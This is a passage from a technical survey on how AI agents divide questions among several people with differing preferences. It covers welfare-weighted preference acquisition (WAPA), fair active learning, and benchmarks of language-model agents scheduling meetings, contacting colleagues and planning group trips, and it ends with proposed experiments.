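Another 22 people gave up, after 8.3 questions on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. The main weakness of a strict target is that it represents people either fully or not at all, and 46% of those who started were left out. Someone who needs 74 questions also has more opportunities to quit than someone who needs 17, so the people who are hardest to learn about may be the most likely to drop out. If their preferences differ from the others', the group's average is wrong even when each individual estimate is accurate. The finishers gave the years of life gained an average weight of 0.37. If the people who quit would have given it 0.20,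 the average for everyone would have been 0.29. An agent with a prior could have made some use of the answers they gave before quitting.

For those who stay, a common target limits the error in the group's utility function, which Zilberstein and colleagues get by averaging everyone's weights. If no individual estimate is off by more than *ε*, the average can't be either. But an accurate average can hide a large individual error. With 26 people, the average would still be within 0.05 if 25 estimates were off by 0.01 and the last by 1.0. An agent that aimed only for an accurate average could therefore misunderstand one member completely, and the individual target prevents that.

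It is less certain that the study achieved equal accuracy in practice, because real people make errors. After the main questions, each participant answered ten more comparisons chosen at random. The estimated weights predicted 75.8% of these answers on average, with a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points between participants. With only ten answers per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. The test is therefore too small to show whether the method was more accurate for some people than for others.

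Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the group's utility function. In simulations with historical data, it achieved 95% of the value of the best allocation possible in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. These figures measure value to the average participant, so a person with unusual weights may have gained much less. The participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates.

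### From fair classifiers to fair questioning

A common target is of little help when the agent has too few questions to reach it for everyone. It then has to decide whose accuracy to improve first. Researchers first studied a related problem in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a human should label.

Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), who knew of no earlier active-learning method that took fairness into account, proposed one in *Fair Active Learning*. One of their examples is a company that wants to predict which customers will repay a loan and can afford to check only some past customers' records. Their method gives each unchecked record the score

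$$\alpha H+(1-\alpha)\big(F_{\text{now}}-\mathbb E[F_{\text{after}}]\big).$$

*H* is the classifier's uncertainty about the record, and *F* is the classifier's unfairness, such as the difference between the rates at which it accepts men and women. The method estimates the unfairness after a check by retraining the classifier with each possible label and weighting the results by how likely each label is. With *α* at 1, the method is ordinary active learning. Anahideh and colleagues suggest starting with a high *α* and lowering it, because estimates of future fairness are poor when the classifier has few labels.

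This kind of fairness concerns the people the classifier judges. The company doesn't ask customers what they want, and a classifier that accepted people at random would count as perfectly fair. Later work came closer to dividing questions among people. Ding and colleagues, in their history of the field, mention a 2021 method by Shekhar and co-workers that divides observations among groups with the worst-off group in mind. They also cite Cai and co-workers (2022), who divided a data-collection budget according to how quickly more data improves the results for each group. Van der Meer and co-workers (2024) chose annotators to capture a range of judgments on subjective language tasks.

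### A value for understanding each person

Ding and colleagues developed Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) in *Who Should We Listen to More?* To their knowledge, it is the first method to treat dividing human feedback as a welfare problem when training a model for people with diverse preferences.

Each person has a preference between two responses to each of *M* prompts. A language model, called the base model, guesses all these preferences, and the agent can replace a limited number of the guesses with people's real answers. A person's **supervision utility**, *U<sub>i</sub>*, is 1 minus the person's average expected squared error, the accuracy measure from the previous section.

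The agent chooses the set of questions *S* that maximises

$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho}}{\rho}.$$

If *ρ* is 0, the logarithm of *U<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) + *ε* replaces the fraction. The formula allows two kinds of priority. One is the weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, which is fixed and expresses how important a person is for the application. For example, a tutoring assistant might give more weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. In the experiments, each member of one target group has *γ* times the weight of each person outside it.

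The curvature *ρ*, which is at most 1, sets how much priority goes to people whom the data represent badly. When *ρ* is 1, a gain in accuracy counts the same for everyone. The lower *ρ* is, the more a gain counts for someone with a low utility, though this priority fades as their utility rises. The shift *ε* is a small positive number that keeps the formula well defined when a utility is zero.

The value of asking person *i* about prompt *j* is approximately

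$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i\times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is now the expected squared error of the guess that the answer would replace. With a curvature of −5 and a shift of 0.5, the last factor is 1.2<sup>−6</sup> for someone with a utility of 0.7 and 1.4<sup>−6</sup> for someone with 0.9. The same gain therefore counts about 2.5 times as much for the first person.

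The shift also affects this ratio, which would be 3.8 with a shift of 0.1 and 1.9 with a shift of 1. In the experiments, a larger shift helped the target group at the expense of the people with the lowest utilities, so whoever sets the shift is deciding how much inequality to accept.

### Estimating the gain before asking

The agent can't know how wrong a guess is until it has heard the answer. WAPA estimates this by asking other language models to predict the same preference. If the base model gives a probability of *p* that the person prefers the first response, and the other models give *μ* on average, the estimated squared error is

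$$s=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2=(p-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The first term on the right measures the difference between the base model's prediction and the others'. The second measures the uncertainty in the others' predictions. If the base model gives 0.9 and the others give 0.3, the estimate is 0.57. If they all give 0.9, it is 0.09, and if they all give 0.5, it is 0.25. The agent therefore prefers questions where the base model seems confident and wrong.

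WAPA then works greedily. It picks the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare, raises that person's estimated utility accordingly, and repeats this until it has used the whole budget. The earlier example of Dana and Eli shows the effect. They have ten preferences each, the expected squared error of a guess is 0.2 for Dana and 0.3 for Eli, and the agent can ask ten questions. With equal weights and a shift of 0.5, the results are:

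| Curvature | Questions to Dana and Eli | Utility of Dana and Eli |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 10 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| −5 | 2 and 8 | 0.84 and 0.94 |
| −22 | 4 and 6 | 0.88 and 0.88 |

Even at a curvature of −5, Eli gets most of the questions, because each answer from him removes more error. He starts behind Dana but ends up well ahead of her. The agent makes their utilities equal only when the curvature is about −22 or lower.

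### Why the greedy choice is exact

Ding and colleagues prove that choosing one question at a time exactly maximizes the estimated welfare in this problem. For most of the problems in earlier sections, this method gives at best an approximate solution.

The proof relies on the fact that a question to one person changes only that person's utility. For each person, the agent can therefore list the possible questions from the highest estimated error to the lowest. Each question on a list adds no more welfare than the one before it, because its answer removes no more error and because the curvature gives an improvement the same or less weight once the person's utility is higher. Since a question to Dana leaves Eli's list unchanged, an agent that always picks the question with the largest gain available ends up with the largest gains overall.

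The value of a joint decision doesn't have this structure. In the trip for three, Ana's answer lost all its value once Ben had answered. WAPA avoids this difficulty because it assigns value to the accuracy of each person's record, whether or not that accuracy changes a decision.

The result also requires the models' guesses to stay fixed. WAPA picks all its questions before any answers arrive, so the agent can send them out together but can't use one answer to choose the next question. Unlike the adaptive survey method in *Whom to Query for What*, WAPA also can't use Dana's answers to improve its guesses about Eli.

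Finally, the maximum is exact only for the *estimated* welfare. If the other language models misjudge someone, the agent will divide its questions based on a wrong estimate.

### What weights and curvature can guarantee

Two more theorems concern the choice of *w* and *ρ*. The first has two parts, one of which is the result from the previous section that maximising average accuracy can fail a group whose needs the agent could have met. Ding and colleagues prove that the agent can leave a group that needs a utility of 1 with a utility arbitrarily close to 0.

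The other part of the theorem is that if the groups don't overlap and some division of the questions meets every group's minimum, then there are weights for which maximising the weighted average (with *ρ* = 1) meets every minimum and achieves the highest unweighted average the minimums allow. Suppose Dana needs a utility of 1 and Eli needs 0.7. An answer from Dana removes an error of 0.2 and one from Eli removes 0.3, so the agent puts all ten questions to Dana if her weight is more than 1.5 times his. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such weights without knowing the errors in advance, and with several groups, raising just one group's weight may not be enough.

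The other theorem shows that curvature can override the weights. If exactly one division maximizes the lowest utility, the agent chooses it when the curvature *ρ* is negative enough, whatever positive weights people have. In the example, with a curvature of −22, the agent gives Dana four questions and Eli six even if Dana's weight is twice Eli's. A high weight may therefore have no effect if the designer also sets a very negative curvature.

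### Results with a fifth of the answers

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA mainly on Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic personas whose preferences also come from a language model. The four main collections, named after Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, contain 67 to 77 personas with more than 600 comparisons each. The base model was the small Qwen3-4B, and three larger models provided the other predictions. The agent could ask for 20% of the answers, and the target group was a random 10% of the personas.

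The table gives average supervision utility, in percent, for the African collection. "Lowest tenth" means the 10% of personas with the lowest utility once the agent has finished asking.

| Method | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Questions on which the larger models disagree | 87.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
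| WAPA, equal weights, *ρ* = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for the target group, *ρ* = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Best choice with all answers known, equal weights, *ρ* = 1 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 97.0 |

Across the four collections and both settings, WAPA beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 to 3.2 percentage points for everyone, by 3.2 to 4.6 for the lowest tenth and by 1.9 to 3.6 for the target group. The last row shows how much is lost by relying on estimates. With equal weights and *ρ* = 1, WAPA achieved 56% to 57% of the improvement in the overall average that was possible with perfect knowledge.

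When Ding and colleagues doubled the target group's weight and left *ρ* at 1, the group's utility rose by 9.0 to 10.1 points. But the agent asked a tenth of the personas more than a third of its questions, and average utility fell both across all personas and among the lowest tenth.

Changing the curvature had a much smaller effect. With equal weights, lowering *ρ* from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the lowest tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. The main reason is probably that the base model guessed all the personas' preferences about equally well. In the African collection, the lowest tenth started at 77% and the average persona at 82%. At those levels, a curvature of −5 makes a gain for the lowest tenth count only about 25% more, whereas doubling a persona's weight makes its gains count 100% more.

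Curvature mattered more in combination with a higher weight. When the target group already had double weight, lowering *ρ* to −5 raised the lowest tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points and the overall average by 0.4 to 0.6, but the target group lost more than half of its gain.

A seemingly simpler rule is to give extra weight to whoever is worst off at the start. Ding and colleagues tested it by targeting the 10% of personas with the lowest estimated utility before any questions. With double weight and a curvature of −5, that group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points compared with equal weights and *ρ* = 1. But the personas who ended up in the lowest tenth did slightly worse, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, as other personas took the first group's place at the bottom.

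### Real respondents with larger differences

Ding and colleagues also applied the method to the recorded answers of 3,130 real people in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey data. The base model's accuracy varied much more from person to person in this data. In the Midwest, for example, the average utility before any questions was 43%, but the lowest tenth had only 24%.

In this case, an agent with perfect knowledge could have raised the lowest tenth by 16 to 18 points, depending on the region, by moving from equal weights and *ρ* = 1 to double weight and *ρ* = −5. The average would have barely fallen. WAPA, which has to rely on estimates, raised the lowest tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points and lowered the average by 0.4 to 0.5. These comparisons change the weights and the curvature together, but extra weight for a random group is unlikely to explain such a large gain at the bottom, so much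 of it probably comes from the curvature. When people differ a lot, the agent's ability to tell whom it misunderstands therefore seems to limit fairness more than the formula does.

However, the utilities were low. The questions had three to five possible answers, and an agent that gave every answer the same probability would score between 60% and 67% without asking anyone. The base model scored 42% to 44%, so it must often have been confident and wrong. Even after WAPA replaced a fifth of the guesses with real answers, the average utility stayed just below 60%. Part of the improvement therefore came from removing errors that a more cautious base model would not have made.

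### Whether the division survives training

WAPA collects data for training, so Ding and colleagues trained the base model on these data and tested how well it predicted preferences on new prompts, both for the same personas and for new ones. They compared it with a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on real answers. With 20% real answers, double weight for the target group and a curvature of −5, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average accuracy between those two models. The best alternative, which also seeks out varied prompts, closed 50% to 59%.

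The differences were small, though. In the African collection, the personas' average utility was 83.4% with training on guesses alone, 84.8% with WAPA, and 85.0% with training on real answers alone.

The welfare setting made hardly any difference after training. In two collections, Ding and colleagues trained models under four combinations of weight and curvature. For the personas in the training data, none of the three averages varied by more than 0.13 points, whereas WAPA's advantage over random questions was at least 0.37 points. In three of the four main collections, the model trained under the setting that favoured the target group predicted that group's preferences slightly worse than the model trained under equal weights, although the group's training data were about 4 points more accurate.

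A likely explanation is that one shared model learns from everybody's answers, so better data about one persona also improve its predictions for others. If so, dividing questions fairly may matter less for an agent that trains a single model on all users' answers than for one that keeps a separate record of each person's preferences and acts on it directly. Ding and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that more accurate data lower an upper limit on the trained model's average error, but they don't prove that the fairest division of questions produces the fairest model.

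Thirteen people also ranked responses from four trained models by how well they suited a persona. They ranked WAPA's responses about as high as those of the model trained only on real answers, and higher than those from random questioning. But this small test used a version of WAPA with equal weights and no curvature, and the raters judged on behalf of fictional people.

In all the experiments, the agent "asked" people by looking up stored answers, so nobody refused, got tired or made a mistake. WAPA also assumes that a single answer settles a preference. If Eli's answers are as noisy as in the first part of this section, the method will overestimate what it gains by asking him and raise his estimated utility too quickly. The agent will then move on to someone else while it is still wrong about his preferences.

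## How language-model agents question several people

A language-model agent normally reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, without first calculating the value of the question it asks. It therefore chooses whom to ask and how to word the question in the same step. Researchers have begun to test how well such agents gather information from groups, but mostly in tasks where the agent doesn't have to ration its questions.

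### Scheduling a meeting

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark that includes 216 meetings to schedule. In half of them, all participants state their availability at the start, while in the other half, some constraints stay private until the agent asks about them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, plays the participants. The agent succeeds if the final time suits everyone who has to attend.

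GLM-5.3 did best, with a success rate of 80.1%, followed by Gemini-3.5-Flash at 73.1%, Claude-Sonnet-5 at 69.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 68.5%. The older Llama-3-70B reached 22.9%. Most models did worse when they had to ask for some of the information. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% with full disclosure to 75.0% with partial disclosure. Success rates also fell, and conversations got longer, as groups grew from two people to 20.

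Some agents settle on a time before asking for all the availability they need. Llama-3-70B often did this, and it could also ignore an answer it already had. In one transcript, a participant called Rupert says on Wednesday he can attend only at 11:00 or 14:00, but the agent announces a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 and lists Rupert among the attendees.

A further experiment suggests that keeping track of several people is harder for these agents than finding missing information. Yang and colleagues replaced the participants with one organiser who answered from everybody's calendars, which raised success by 15 to 32 percentage points for the four models they tested. With full disclosure, when there was nothing left to discover, GPT-5.2's success rose from 63.0% to 94.4%. Hiding some of the participants' constraints had lowered it by only 6.5 points. The organiser may also have been easier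 to deal with because she had no wishes of her own to defend.

The absolute rates depend on which model plays the participants. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini in that role, success fell by 3 to 28 points. The agent also has little reason to choose between people in this test, because it can address the whole group in one message and an extra question uses at most one more turn.

### Finding the person who knows

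*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark in which choosing whom to contact matters more. An employee of a fictitious organisation gives the agent a task, but colleagues hold some of the documents the agent needs. The agent can search a directory that vaguely describes what each person knows, and it can message people individually. The benchmark has 500 questions about data tables and 200 requests for summaries of news articles.

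Jhamtani and colleagues measure the quality of the result and count the messages and words exchanged. They also calculate what share of the people contacted were needed (precision) and what share of the people needed were contacted (recall). The table shows the results for the data questions with GPT-4-turbo.

| Agent | Answer score out of 100 | Messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 | – |
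| Sends everyone the user's question once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 37% |
| Chooses whom to contact | 54.8 | 9.0 | 61% |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 | 100% |

The agent that chose its contacts gave better answers with fewer messages than the one that wrote to everybody. It could also reword its questions and follow up on replies, so its choice of people doesn't explain the whole difference. Its recall was 89%, so it missed about one in nine of the people it needed.

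Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 of the agent's imperfect answers. In 30% of them, the agent failed to contact everyone relevant and gave a wrong answer. In another 20%, it missed people but told the user that its information was incomplete. In 25%, its questions were so narrow or badly worded that coworkers concluded they had nothing useful to offer. The agent had particular trouble with tasks where the person listed in the directory knew only who else had the information, scoring 38.0 on them.

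These results come from older models, so current ones may do better. The simulated colleagues seem to have been reasonably realistic. When real people took one of the roles in 100 tasks, the agent scored 50, compared with 44 in the full simulation.

The agent in PeopleJoin serves only the employee who gave it the task and treats that employee's colleagues as sources of information. Colleagues lose only the time they spend answering, so one the agent never contacts loses nothing. Jhamtani et al. leave the problem of dividing the work of answering fairly to future research.

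### Learning what a group wants

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the allocation problem. An agent plans a trip for a group of two to six people with private and often conflicting preferences, each classed as "must", "prefer", "avoid" or "reject". The simulated members reveal one to three preferences in an opening message, then speak only when the agent addresses them by name or when a plan violates something they feel strongly about. The agent has 15 to 25 rounds of conversation, depending on the task's difficulty, so it has to decide whom to address.

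The benchmark has 650 tasks and gives separate scores for what the agent learns and how good its plan is. *Completeness* is the percentage of the group's preferences that the agent records correctly. A member's utility is the sum of points gained or lost, 2 for each strong preference and 1 for each weak one. *Fairness* is the lowest utility in the group as a percentage of the highest.

| Model | Completeness | Average utility | Fairness |
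|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.0 | 10.47 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31.0 | 9.66 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0 | 7.21 | 48.1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned twice as much as Qwen3.6-Max, but its plans were only slightly better and fairer. GPT-5.1 learned as much as Qwen3.6-Max but produced much worse plans, so these models also differ in how well they use what they learn. No model produced a feasible itinerary more than 12% of the time, so most of these scores are for plans that could not be carried out.

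The scores can't show whether an agent neglected someone. Completeness pools the whole group's preferences. If Dana and Eli have ten each, an agent that learns all of Dana's and none of Eli's scores 50%, as does one that learns five from each. Low fairness can have several causes. The agent may have asked one person few questions, that person's preferences may conflict with everyone else's, or that person may have fewer preferences with which to earn points.

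### Which questions models think are worth asking

Tests with a single respondent measure more directly how well an agent chooses its questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, in which one person knows facts that the agent's records lack. That person answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent can't just ask whether there is anything else it should know.

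For each hidden fact, a solver calculates the minimax regret of not knowing whether it holds. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but this is a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't change it. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 first.

Current models were only slightly more likely to learn a relevant fact than its irrelevant twin. Before submitting a first plan, three of the four models learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. On 17 larger tasks the difference disappeared, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task.

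The missing information made the plans much worse. On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is one that nobody can carry out, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start. The model could therefore solve the problems but didn't gather the information it needed.

Part of the difficulty is that the value of one fact depends on which others the agent knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 if the agent knows only its records, but 0.141 once it knows the other hidden facts. An agent following the myopic rule would therefore have no reason to ask about the limit at first.

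In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) simulated interviews about controversial topics to study whether models recognise that they already have an answer. At each of 100 steps, a model rated seven views the respondent might hold, and the next question was about the highest-rated view. Changing only the model raised the average number of topics covered from 23 to 45.

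Qwen2.5-14B gave an average rating of 0.82 to views very similar to ones the respondent had already confirmed when it wasn't given the earlier answers. The rating fell to 0.26 when it was given those answers and the prompt said that repetition was less valuable. Without that instruction, adding the earlier answers barely changed the rating, from 0.90 to 0.89. Some smaller models didn't give repeated views lower ratings even when the prompt told them to.

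If models treat groups the same way, they may waste questions on people who think alike, unless instructed not to. De Lima and Yang simulated only one respondent, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Models can also fail to notice that they need to ask. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on mobile-phone tasks for a single user. The agents had the most trouble recognising which information only the user could supply.

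One remedy is to let an explicit rule decide when to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) deals with several agents that need one person's attention. In its case study, GPT-6.1 Sol does the work, while a separate policy decides when each agent asks and which question the person answers. Neither method has to choose between people with conflicting preferences.

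### Testing whom the agent asks

None of these experiments measures whether an agent chooses respondents by the value of their answers, or whether the people it questions less get worse outcomes. Researchers could measure both by using small groups and fixing the members' true preferences in advance.

The trip for three would test how well an agent chooses whom to ask. The agent learns the two possible margins for each person and may then ask one question. Ben's answer is worth 1.5, Ana's 0.5 and Chloe's nothing, so an agent that asks at random gains 0.67 on average. A model's score would be how far its average gain rises from 0.67 towards 1.5.

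To rule out other explanations, researchers would shuffle the names, job titles and speaking order between trials. They would also have Chloe write as often and as insistently as Ben. Her answer would then seem important but couldn't change the booking, so she would serve the same purpose as the twins in Tang and colleagues' tasks.

When the agent can ask several questions, researchers should calculate how much expected welfare it loses by asking its chosen question rather than the best one, assuming that it continues optimally. The immediate EVOI of each question would be the wrong measure because it can undervalue a first question. A computer can calculate the loss exactly for such small groups.

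### Testing what happens to people it asks less

For the second measurement, the researchers have to decide how many questions each person gets. If the agent decided, the people it asked few questions would often be those who cared least, and they might get their way less often just because they cared less.

Suppose Dana's and Eli's margins between the lake and the city are each the sum of ten independent parts, such as the drive, the food and the price. Each part is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.1, and each answer reveals one part exactly. The agent gets ten answers, then books a trip. The table shows how often its choice would match each person's preference, and the expected total margin, counting the city as 0.

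| Answers from Dana and Eli | How the agent uses them | Matches Dana | Matches Eli | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Adds up all the answers | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.40 |
| 9 and 1 | Adds up all the answers | 85.6% | 53.2% | 0.40 |
| 9 and 1 | Gives each person's average answer equal weight | 59.7% | 59.7% | 0.24 |
| All 20 | Adds up all the answers | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.56 |

Adding up the answers is the best strategy here, because the agent has no reason to expect the unknown parts to favour either option. With this strategy, the expected total is the same for both divisions of the ten answers, but when Eli gives only one answer, he gets his way only slightly more often than by chance. The design therefore separates the division's effect on individuals from its effect on efficiency.

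A language model may not add up the answers correctly. It might summarise each person's replies as an overall opinion and give the two opinions similar weight, roughly as in the third row. Dana and Eli would then fare equally well, but the expected total would fall by 40%. A model might also favour Dana even more than the second row predicts, because she takes up more of the conversation. The experiment would show which of these patterns a model follows most closely.

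The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Researchers would need about 200 decisions in each condition, close to the number of meetings in Muses-Bench, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in Eli's rate from 66.7% to 53.2% at the usual 5% significance level. They should swap Dana's and Eli's roles in half the trials, in case the model favours one of them for another reason.

Simulated users would make the experiment cheap, but they can correct the agent more readily than real people do. When Tang and colleagues' agent proposed a wrong plan, real people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Researchers could check their results with real participants by assigning each participant a value for every part of the trip and paying them according to the agent's choice. Researchers would still know the true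 preferences, but participants would have a reason to exaggerate them. A first round should require participants to report their assigned values, so that researchers don't confuse any effect of unequal questioning with the effect of dishonest answers.
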